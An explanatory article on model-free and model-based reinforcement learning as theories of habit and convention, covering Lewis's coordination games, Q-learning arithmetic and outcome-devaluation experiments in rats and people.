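# Model-free and model-based learning, habit, and social conventions

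## What are habits, and what are social conventions?

A habit is a learned response that a situation sets off and that persists for a time even when the person no longer wants its outcome. A social convention, such as driving on the right, is a partly arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it sustains itself once most people follow it. Psychologists and neuroscientists study habits, usually in one person or animal at a time, while philosophers and economists have done much of the work on conventions.

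Habits and social conventions are both topics in reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal, person or computer program learns to choose better actions from the rewards it receives. Researchers distinguish model-free learning, in which the learner estimates the value of actions directly from past rewards, from model-based learning, in which it learns what its actions lead to and works out the consequences before choosing. Many psychologists have used model-free learning as a theory of habit. Köster, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, extended this idea to groups in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). They simulated populations of model-free learners and argued that some human conventions may rest on habit-like learning, without explicit reasoning.

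### Habits and goal-directed actions

Suppose a woman drives to work along the same roads five days a week. On Saturday she sets out for a friend's house, and the first two miles are the same as her commute. Where the routes split, she turns towards the office, even though she knows the way to her friend's and doesn't want to go to work. This turn is a habit, triggered by the junction where she has made it on hundreds of mornings. If she had taken the other road because she expected it to lead to her friend's house, that would have been a goal-directed action, which is something a person does because they expect it to bring about an outcome they want now.

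The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action should reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the person should want that outcome when choosing. On Saturday the driver knows where her turn leads, but the turn does not reflect that knowledge. According to *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), cognitive neuroscientists commonly define habits as automatic behaviours that stimuli trigger, without any representation of a current goal driving them. Other disciplines use the word differently.

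In everyday speech, people use the word even more loosely, for almost anything they do often, though many reserve it for vices. In the technical sense, doing something often is not enough to make it a habit. On a Tuesday, the same turn takes the woman to the office, where she wants to go, and a passenger could not tell whether she turned in order to get there or because the junction triggered the turn. According to *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, habits become evident when they conflict with a person's current goals and the person carries them out anyway.

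A habit doesn't have to be bad, either. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives the example of a runner whose last sip of morning coffee prompts her to put on her running shoes, so she may never consider whether she is in the mood. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe habits as growing out of repetition in specific, stable contexts, where they spare people the mental work of planning. But habits are also rigid. When an outcome loses its appeal, goal-directed behaviour typically changes, whereas a habit can persist. Similarly, someone who has always driven a manual car keeps making the practised responses when first driving an automatic. Most drivers adjust with practice, which is why the definition includes the words "for a time".

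### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning has a more exact vocabulary for all this. A *reward* is a number that measures how good the immediate result of an action is for the learner: food for a hungry rat, points in a game, a clear road for a driver in a hurry. The *value* of a situation or an action is the total reward that the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less than early ones. Köster and colleagues write the value that their simulated agents try to maximise in the standard way:

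$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a driver can take a slow road that gives her a reward of $-1$ now, because of the delay, and 10 two steps later. The value of that road is $-1 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 7.1$. A pleasant road with a reward of 2 now and nothing afterwards has a value of only 2. A learner that chose by value would take the slow road, even though the pleasant road has the higher immediate reward.

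A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At the junction on a Saturday, the woman's policy might be to take her friend's road nine times in ten and the office road once. The policy doesn't specify how she chooses. Model-free learners use stored estimates of value, and model-based learners calculate values from what they know about the consequences, but on an ordinary weekday both might turn the same way with the same probability.

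For a driver alone on the roads, value depends on the roads and her own policy. When other people are driving, it also depends on their policies. Keeping to the right has a high value where everyone else does the same and a very low one where everyone else keeps to the left.

### Coordination games and conventions

The dominant account of convention in philosophy comes from *Convention* (1969), in which the American philosopher David Lewis analysed situations he called coordination problems. For example, two people want to meet and do not much care where. When a telephone call drops, one person must call back while the other waits. Campers looking for firewood need to go in different directions to avoid searching the same ground twice. In each case, each person does best by fitting in with what the others do, and more than one combination of choices would work. A game with this structure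 is called a coordination game.

The simplest example has two players and two options. *Convention for One* (2026), a paper on Lewis's theory, uses it to represent two drivers who must each choose a side of the road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0.

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
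| **Driver A keeps right** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither gains by moving to the right alone, because that driver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash: a combination of behaviours in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both keeping right is another Nash equilibrium, for the same reason. A mismatch is not one, because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by changing sides.

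So the game has two stable solutions, and the payoffs favour neither. There is also a third, unstable equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a fair coin. Each then gets 1/2 on average and cannot do better by changing strategy alone. But if B keeps left with probability $p$, A's average payoff is $p$ for keeping left and $1-p$ for keeping right, so if B favours one side even slightly, A has a reason to favour it too.

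The payoffs also determine how sure a person needs to be of what the others will do. In the two-driver game, anything above an even chance is enough. In another of Lewis's examples, each person gets 3 if both choose the better option and 1 if both choose the other. If they choose differently, the person who chose the better option gets $-26$ and the other gets 0. If $p$ is the probability that the other person chooses the better option, choosing it is worthwhile only if $3p - 26(1-p)$ exceeds $1-p$, which requires $p$ to be above 0.9. Two people can therefore both know which solution is better and still sensibly settle for the worse one if neither is sure enough of the other.

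For Lewis, a population has a convention when it keeps solving such a problem in the same way. His first definition sets three conditions on a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation: everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The fuller version that philosophers usually discuss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds two conditions. There must have been another possible regularity that people would also have wanted to follow if the others had followed it. And all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

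His best example comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other person waited, though the person called, or the older of the two, could as easily have done it. Each successful reconnection gave people more reason to expect the original caller to ring back the next time, and that expectation was their reason to conform. Conventions sustain themselves in this way without anyone enforcing them.

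People may prefer different solutions. Two friends who want to dine together may prefer different restaurants, so that eating at one gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, eating at the other gives them 1 and 2, and eating apart gives them both 0. Eating together at either restaurant is still an equilibrium. The friends agree that they should coordinate but disagree about where, so their problem is harder than the two drivers' problem.

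Whether an act is a habit therefore depends on what produces it in one person, while whether it is conventional depends on a pattern across many people. An Englishwoman who drifts to the left on her first morning driving in France is acting from habit, but the convention there is to drive on the right. Still, the two overlap. *Convention for One* argues that individuals have conventions with themselves, and gives the example of a busy cat owner who always feeds her cats just before bed because she cannot otherwise remember whether she has done it. The routine coordinates her morning self with her evening self, and feeding them every morning would have worked too. Most accounts reserve the word "convention" for groups, and the philosopher Andrei Marmor objected that a person, unlike two strangers, is not ignorant of her own past behaviour. The example shows that a routine can coordinate one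 person's actions over time, but not that a routine would be enough between people who have different aims and cannot consult each other's memories.

### Conventions and norms

Lewis thought that driving on the right is a convention even though it is also the law and the police punish people who ignore it. He would drive on the left if everyone else did, "highway patrol or no highway patrol", because the wish to avoid a collision outweighs the fines. Fines that agree with the convention are superfluous.

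A norm backed by sanctions works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, typically visible as common patterns of behaviour that social pressure keeps in place. With a rule against littering, for example, people are tempted to drop a wrapper even when everyone else complies, because it saves them the walk to a bin. Without disapproval the rule may well fail, whereas drivers would still keep to one side of the road.

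Many patterns are both conventions and norms. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because people who break one disappoint others as well as themselves, and the others will reproach them. Some philosophers go further. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, even though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis's account implies that this convention no longer exists, but Gilbert thinks it does because people in the circle still ought to send the notes. Köster and colleagues avoid the dispute by following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that convention depends only on expectations about what others *will* do, and that expectations about what others think one *should* do belong to the study of norms.

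### Must people reason about each other?

Lewis took much of his theory from David Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* that appeared in 1740. Hume observed that two men who pull the oars of a boat do so by convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". He thought promising was itself a convention, so promises could not explain conventions in general, and people had to be able to coordinate before they could make binding agreements.

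Hume's text supports two explanations of how the rowers coordinate. He wrote that the rule of leaving other people's possessions alone arises gradually, through "our repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it", which sounds like learning from bad results. But he also held that people restrain themselves only because they expect others to do the same.

Lewis based his account of convention on people's expectations of one another. His rowers constantly adjust their stroke to the rate that each expects the other to keep. For people with no experience to go on, he described how one might predict what another will do by copying the other's reasoning, including the other's attempt to copy one's own, and so on. He did not think anyone goes through many layers of this, and he gave a large role to precedent, the fact that a solution worked last time. But reasons still mattered in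 his account, so a child who follows the conventions of a language without any reason for doing so is not a party to them.

Critics have long found this too demanding. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is surely conventional, although they would deny that any alternative exists. In *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, Smit (2016) lists several basic objections to Lewis's account, including that it requires people to understand their own situation too well.

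Köster and colleagues point out that two of Hume's rowers who shared no language could still find a common stroke by trial and error, and would have to find a new one the same way if the wind changed. They contrast this with an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to imagine meeting someone in New York without having arranged a place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and they could not have reached that answer by trial and error because they had only one try.

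Part of the disagreement is about words. If a convention requires mutual expectations by definition, then learners without expectations cannot have one, however well they coordinate. The definition at the start of this section, a partly arbitrary solution that keeps itself going, leaves open a question about mechanisms, which is whether people must reason about each other to reach a convention and keep to it, or can do so by trial and error. The answer would help psychologists explain how automatic and deliberate processes each contribute when people follow shared rules, which is still an open problem. Designers of groups of artificial agents would learn whether programs that learn only from their own rewards can fall into conventions that nobody planned, and how slowly they might leave them when circumstances change.

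## How do model-free and model-based learners choose?

Trial and error can lead people to a shared solution only if each result changes what they do next. Model-free and model-based learners both use results to estimate the value of each action in each situation, but they compute the estimate differently. Researchers write this estimate as $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the situation, or state, and $a$ is the action.

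A learner that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether another had improved. A common rule therefore makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner favours actions with higher estimates. With two actions estimated at 1 and 0 and $\beta = 2$, the learner takes the first about 88% of the time.

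### Model-free learning: correcting a stored value

The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. As Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it, the method allows a learner to act well without building a map of its surroundings. The learner keeps a table with one cached value for every pair of situation and action. After each action it corrects one entry:

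$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The arrow means that the expression on the right replaces the old value on the left. The reward just received is $r$, and $s'$ is the learner's new situation. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest cached value among the actions available in $s'$, and the learner uses it as an estimate of all the rewards still to come. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks this estimate, as in the previous section.

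The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old value gives the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome was better than expected and negative when it was worse. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. Suppose a driver's cached value for a road is 5. She takes it, gets a reward of 2, and reaches a junction where the best option has a cached value of 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is $2 + 0.9 \times 6 = 7.4$ and the error is 2.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cached value rises to 5.24.

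The learner updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. It can learn before it reaches the final outcome, but a reward changes the values of earlier actions slowly. Suppose a rat presses a lever and then fetches a pellet worth 1 from a tray, with $\alpha = 0.1$, no discounting and all cached values starting at 0. On the first trial, pressing brings no immediate reward and leads to a situation whose cached value is still 0, so the value of pressing doesn't change. The value of fetching the pellet rises to 0.1. The value of pressing first rises on the second trial, to 0.01. After ten trials, the value of fetching is 0.65 and the value of pressing is 0.26, although both actions have led to a pellet every time.

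Watkins and Dayan proved that, with enough experience, the values converge on the true values of the best possible behaviour, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, the rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes that the chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on the current situation and action. This assumption is reasonable for a rat alone with a lever, but it fails for a driver among other drivers who are still learning, because the value of keeping right changes as the others change their behaviour. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a group of such learners will settle on any stable behaviour.

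### Model-based learning: working out the consequences

A model-based learner stores the current value of each outcome and the transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. It can learn these probabilities by tracking which situations follow each action. An unexpected situation produces a state prediction error, and the learner raises the probability of that transition whether or not a reward came with it.

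To choose, the learner searches forward through this model. In the simple case where rewards come only at the end of a sequence, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and the value of a final situation is just the current worth of its outcome. The formula has the learner consider each situation that might follow, assume the best choice there, and average the results by their probabilities.

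Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which leads to a clear road worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a jam worth 0 otherwise, or a ring road that is always worth 7. A model-based driver calculates the value of the bridge as $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, so she prefers it. If she hears on the radio that the bridge is jammed, she sets the chance of a clear road to 0 and takes the ring road. The radio report doesn't change a model-free driver's cached values of 8 and 7, so she still takes the bridge. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, she would have to sit in the jam twice before her value for the bridge fell below 7.

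Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* why a model-free learner can't correct its cached value when it gets such news. The cached value is a single sum over everything that has tended to follow the action. The learner has no record of how much of the 8 came from the bridge being clear, so it can't subtract that part.

### A pellet that makes the rat ill

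If a rat's lever press always brings a pellet worth 1, and we treat pressing and eating as one step, then after long training the cached value of pressing is 1. A planner also calculates $1 \times 1 = 1$, so we couldn't tell a model-free rat from a model-based one by behaviour alone. Then the rat eats some pellets away from the lever and becomes ill, which makes a pellet worth $-0.5$.

The model-based rat has learned that pressing brings a pellet and that pellets are now bad. The next time it sees the lever, it computes the value of pressing as $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it stops pressing at once, even though pressing has never led to a bad result.

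The model-free rat still has a cached value of 1 for pressing, because the illness did not follow a press. The value can change only when the rat presses again and eats what comes out. The first such press gives a prediction error of $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the value falls to 0.85. Each further press removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after $n$ presses

$$Q_n = -0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.9^n$$

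| Bad pellets eaten after pressing | Cached value of pressing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 11 | −0.03 |

The value drops below zero at the eleventh press. A faster learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ would need two presses, and a slower one with $\alpha = 0.01$ would need 110. If eating were a separate step that always followed the press, bootstrapping would add a delay. The first bad pellet would not affect the value of pressing, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ that value would take 23 presses to drop below zero.

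Psychologists use this difference in outcome devaluation experiments, where they make a reward unwanted and then test the animal without delivering any more of it. The model-free rat keeps pressing for a while and then gives up. This temporary persistence matches the definition of a habit.

### Computation against experience

Planning many steps ahead can be slow and inaccurate. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions, even before allowing for chance events. A planner must either search them all, which takes time and memory, or leave some out and risk missing the best. Any errors in its model also build up the further ahead it looks. Choosing from cached values takes one look-up per action, however distant the rewards.

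The model-free learner needs more experience than the planner. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that it throws away information about the specific outcomes of its actions and has to pass corrections back from each situation to the one before. The planner can apply a single observation everywhere it matters. For example, a rat that plans can immediately revalue every route to a tray after finding a new pellet there.

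Drummond and Niv mention a third strategy, recalling a particular past episode that went well and repeating it. This may suit a learner with very little experience of a task, when neither an average of past rewards nor a model of the surroundings is reliable yet.

### Which method should be in control?

If the brain uses both methods, it needs a way to decide between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that it should rely on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. They also linked the two methods to psychologists' distinction between habits and goal-directed actions, proposing the now standard view that model-free learning produces habits and model-based learning produces goal-directed actions.

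Uncertainty here means not knowing the true value, which is different from risk. A bet that wins a dollar if a fair coin lands heads and loses a dollar if it lands tails is risky, but someone who knows the coin is fair can be sure that the bet's average value is zero. In the 2005 model, each method keeps a probability distribution over possible values instead of a single number. The variance measures the uncertainty, and the method with the smaller variance supplies the value for that choice.

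Suppose that after the rat's illness the cached value of pressing is 1 with a variance of 0.02, and the planned value is $-0.5$ with a variance of 0.03. The rat uses the cached value because its variance is lower, and keeps pressing. Daw and colleagues note that a brain could instead average the two values, weighted by certainty. The average would be $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.4$, so the rat would still press. Relying on certainty can favour the wrong method because becoming ill away from the lever doesn't make the cached value less certain.

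In the simulations, rats pressed a lever and then went to a food tray. The model-based and model-free methods began equally uncertain, but model-based uncertainty fell faster because that method made better use of each trial. Neither method's uncertainty fell to zero, because both allowed for changes in the world and so gave old observations less weight. With long training, the model-free value of pressing the lever became the more certain one, and the simulated rats kept pressing after the food lost its value. At the tray, one step from the food, the model-based method remained more certain. It also remained more certain at the lever when two actions earned different foods, because the experience was then split between the two actions.

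Real rats had shown much the same pattern, though Daw and colleagues considered the evidence for the tray less persuasive than the rest. The match is qualitative, and it depends on their assumption that each step of search adds a fixed amount of error, which represents the difficulty of calculating far ahead. Because of this error, the planner eventually becomes less reliable than the model-free learner at the lever. Unless planning two steps ahead is noticeably harder for a rat than planning one, the theory doesn't explain why long training produces habits.

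Later models estimate each method's reliability from its recent errors. In the version in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), state prediction errors determine the model-based learner's uncertainty, reward prediction errors determine the model-free learner's, and the more reliable method gets more control. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) reports that participants planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on model-free choice when both complexity and uncertainty were high.

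A rule based only on uncertainty would always select planning if planning were always slightly more accurate, even for a trivial choice that took ten minutes to work out. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) also counts the reward an animal loses while it thinks. An animal that earns two pellets a minute loses one by thinking for thirty seconds, so it should plan only if planning is likely to improve its choice by more than one pellet. When one action has long been clearly best, further thought will rarely change the choice, so a habit is good enough. When two actions look equally good, planning may still be worth the time, which is another explanation for why rats with two foods stay goal-directed.

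Planning sometimes brings no benefit. Akam and colleagues simulated model-based and model-free learners on a widely used two-stage laboratory task in which the probabilities of reward drift. The model-based learner, which plans, won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. In a simplified version with bigger differences between good and bad options, the model-based learner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. Yet people do plan on the original task when it has been explained to them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people plan only when the benefit outweighs the effort, unless they overestimate what planning will earn them or find the effort too small to matter.

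Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, offer a different reason for having two systems. Their simulated agent learns a simple default policy and a more complex one that can override it. The agent maximises its reward minus penalties for the complexity of the default and for every departure from it, so the default comes to hold the behaviour that is useful most often. In a navigation task with one frequent and one rare goal, the full agent could reach either. Without the complex policy, it went to the frequent goal even when the cue indicated the rare one. This resembles a habit, but both policies are networks that learn from reward, and neither has to search a model of the world, so a division between simple and complex behaviour need not be one between model-free and model-based learning.

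The two methods can also work together on a single choice. A chess player may think a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by experience. Similarly, a learner can search a few steps ahead and use cached values to estimate what follows. The cached values save computation, and the search corrects them where something nearby has changed. The learner could also use planning to train its cached values.

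### The two methods in the brain

Researchers usually attribute model-free and model-based learning to two loops connecting the cortex with the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The loop through the putamen (dorsolateral striatum in rats) supports habits and model-free learning, with the chemical messenger dopamine carrying reward prediction errors. The loop through the prefrontal cortex and the caudate (dorsomedial striatum in rats) supports goal-directed action and planning. Damage to either loop in rats generally leaves the other in control of behaviour.

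Recent work on people supports the habit half of this proposal. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, scanned 199 people while they learned to swipe for coins. Activity in the left posterior putamen during learning predicted who would later keep swiping for a coin that had lost its value. The prediction was modest, scoring 0.67 for healthy people whose data the researchers had set aside and 0.74 for psychiatric patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting behavior after devaluation also doesn't establish that the putamen was storing cached values.

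Studies that look for model-free and model-based signals in the brain find more overlap. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 neurons in two macaques. Neurons in the caudate and the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, carried values that matched planning. Caudate and putamen neurons fired more for a large current reward and less after a large previous one, as a reward prediction error should. But when the researchers pooled the neurons within each of the four regions they studied, every region carried both kinds of value. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had expected a purely model-free signal in the human ventral striatum but also found a mixture. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue from such results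 that habits should not simply be equated with model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning, because the circuits for the two kinds of behaviour are distinct while the signals for the two kinds of learning largely overlap.

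## How do experimenters tell a habit from a goal-directed act?

Brain recordings don't yet show whether a particular act is a habit, so researchers rely on behaviour. Since habitual and goal-directed acts can look the same, experimenters change something that matters only to an animal acting for an outcome and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard procedure is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats in 1981. A hungry rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unwanted while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat pellets until it is full or by feeding it pellets and giving it lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

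Experimenters devalue the food away from the lever because a rat that became ill just after pressing would have a bad experience of pressing itself, and would press less even if it had no idea of the outcome. They also withhold pellets during the test, because the rat could learn from them. The model-free rat in the previous section stopped pressing after eleven bad pellets, so an experimenter who counted presses over a whole session with pellets might not be able to distinguish it from a planner. Without pellets, any early drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already knew.

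In a test without pellets, every rat eventually stops pressing the lever, and a rat that has just eaten its fill may also be less active in general. Experimenters therefore measure the difference between how often a rat performs the devalued action and how often it performs one whose food has kept its value.

After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Adams then found that rats with much more training kept pressing. In 1985 Dickinson used such findings to distinguish actions from habits. He argued that long practice strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response, until the response no longer depends on the outcome's value.

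The effect of long training depends on the experiment's design. Rats that can work for two foods tend to stay goal-directed (see the previous section). Habits form faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, more presses bring more pellets, whereas on an interval schedule a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. One proposed explanation is that a rat pressing at a steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses track of what its presses achieve. Rafei and colleagues note that researchers have had trouble replicating some of the rodent results too.

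In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The reduced hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Rats apparently have to learn by eating that a pellet is worth less to them in that state. A rat without this experience could know exactly what the lever does and still have no reason to stop pressing it.

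### Contingency degradation

A second test leaves the food as attractive as ever but removes the need to work for it. In contingency degradation, experimenters start delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses. The quantity they change is the difference that pressing makes:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{no press})$$

Suppose that in any second a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.1 if it presses and gets nothing if it rests, so $\Delta P = 0.1$. The experimenters then add free pellets until the probability is 0.1 whether or not the rat presses, and $\Delta P$ falls to 0. If the effort of a press is as bad as losing 0.02 pellets, pressing is now worth 0.08 pellets and resting 0.10. A goal-directed rat that has noticed the change should stop pressing, while a habitual one should continue for a time.

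A model-free learner would also stop eventually. Its cached value for pressing is still correct at 0.08, but its value for resting is out of date at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of resting would need an average of 16 seconds of rest to overtake that of pressing, and a rat that presses nearly all the time rarely rests. But a planner must also learn the new probabilities from experience, so the test compares two speeds of learning. This makes it less decisive than devaluation, where the planner needs no further experience of the lever. Free pellets also draw the rat to the food tray and leave it less time to press. To allow for this, experimenters can train two actions that earn different foods and give away only one food. A goal-directed rat should then cut back mainly on the action that earned the free food.

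### Training people for longer

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues adapted the devaluation procedure for people. Their 31 volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

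Many other studies have used a quicker method, the slips-of-action task. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical version. Volunteers see a closed box with an animal on the front and learn by trial and error which of two keys to press. The correct key reveals another animal inside and earns points, while the wrong key opens an empty box. For example, pressing the right-hand key for the flamingo box might reveal a donkey. After 96 trials with six boxes, a screen shows the six animals found inside, with two crossed out. Opening a box that contains a crossed-out animal now loses points. The closed boxes then appear for one second each, and volunteers must press the correct key for boxes with valuable animals and hold back for the rest. If the donkey is crossed out, pressing the key for the flamingo box is a slip of action. The final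 score is the difference between how often a person responds for valuable animals and for devalued ones.

De Wit and colleagues tried to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. They ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, with 304 people in all.

| Task | How one outcome lost its value | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
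| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Experimenters removed one earphone | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Slips of action, with coins as rewards | A "stock market crash" made some coins costly | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture, in the same people |
| Tricomi's snack task, in New York | People ate one snack until they had had enough | 64 | One day or three |
| Tricomi's snack task, in Amsterdam | People ate one snack until they had had enough | 51 | One day or three |

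People responded less for the devalued outcome in every experiment, and longer training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any of them. People cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74 percentage points in the shock experiment and 79 in the noise experiment, and barely changed their responses to the other signal. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials adjusted somewhat less than the group with 4, but the group with 96 trials did not. The Amsterdam volunteers who trained for three days pressed 11,407 times on average, compared with 2,105 for the one-day group, and were just as ready to stop.

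These results are moderate evidence that training length made no difference. The data from the last three experiments were about four times as likely if training length had no effect as if it had one, while the data from the first two favoured neither possibility. De Wit and colleagues also found a possible flaw in the original study. Tricomi's volunteers heard only on their first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, but the three-day group heard it two days earlier, so they could have kept pressing because the instruction had faded from memory rather than out of habit. In both replications, volunteers heard the instruction every day.

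### Why do some people keep pressing?

*Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of whether training length has an effect. Four laboratories registered their plans in advance and repeated the snack experiment outside a scanner with 306 people. Training length had no significant effect in any of their five samples.

Individuals differed in ways the averages did not show. About 94 people clearly cut back on the snack they had eaten, but the other 212 hardly changed their behaviour. This larger group included 68% of the people who had trained for one day and 71% of those who had trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task may turn most people's behaviour into a habit within a day, so that longer training adds little.

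They also had questionnaires from 199 of the volunteers. Among those with little anxiety and worry, longer training did go with less sensitivity to devaluation, while more anxious people were insensitive from the start. Anxious people are less likely to volunteer for scanner studies, which might explain why Tricomi's study gave a different result. But the analysis was exploratory, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not find the pattern in their own study. They also cite a replication inside a scanner in which training length again made no difference.

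Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that the people who kept pressing had formed habits. Someone who has eaten too many sweets may still want to earn more for later, knowing that nobody will make them eat the sweets now. The researchers therefore used gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and after training told their 107 volunteers that one of the two would now lose them money. Training length had no significant effect on how much people adjusted. Only 36 people fell into the less sensitive group this time, and even they cut back somewhat. The group included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what one would expect if practice were building a habit.

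In this experiment and in the data from two earlier ones, including Pool and colleagues', people who adjusted less also tended to report a smaller difference in how much they liked the two rewards. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. The scoring may explain some of the rest, because a person who pressed rarely during training could stop completely and still count as insensitive, since their rate had little room to fall. The money experiment is also limited because it had no comparison group that ate snacks, and an announcement about losing money may prompt people to think in a way that being full does not.

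### What can persistence show?

The dispute is hard to settle because a devaluation test is more informative when people stop than when they carry on. Someone who stops at once must have known what the action brought and taken account of its new worth. Someone who carries on may have a habit, but may also have forgotten which outcome follows, not learned that it has changed, or still want it. If the woman who turns towards her office on a Saturday has forgotten what day it is, she is pursuing a goal on a false belief, though the turn looks just like a habit.

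A single score also can't distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control. This matters in psychiatry because researchers have used slips of action as evidence that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder form habits too readily. In one study that de Wit and colleagues discuss, these patients' slips were related to their knowledge of which response led to which outcome, but not to how well they had learned which response went with which picture. De Wit and colleagues think the slips reflect poor goal-directed control. Healthy people's scores on devaluation tests also correlate with model-based but not model-free scores on the two-step task, which the next section covers.

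Experimenters can rule out some alternative explanations for persistence. They usually offer rats the food directly to confirm that the animals no longer want it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend also checking each person, since some may still want the reward even if average liking falls. Varying the length of training helps too, because misunderstanding the instructions shouldn't become more common with practice. Persistence that grows with repetition is therefore better evidence of habit than persistence alone.

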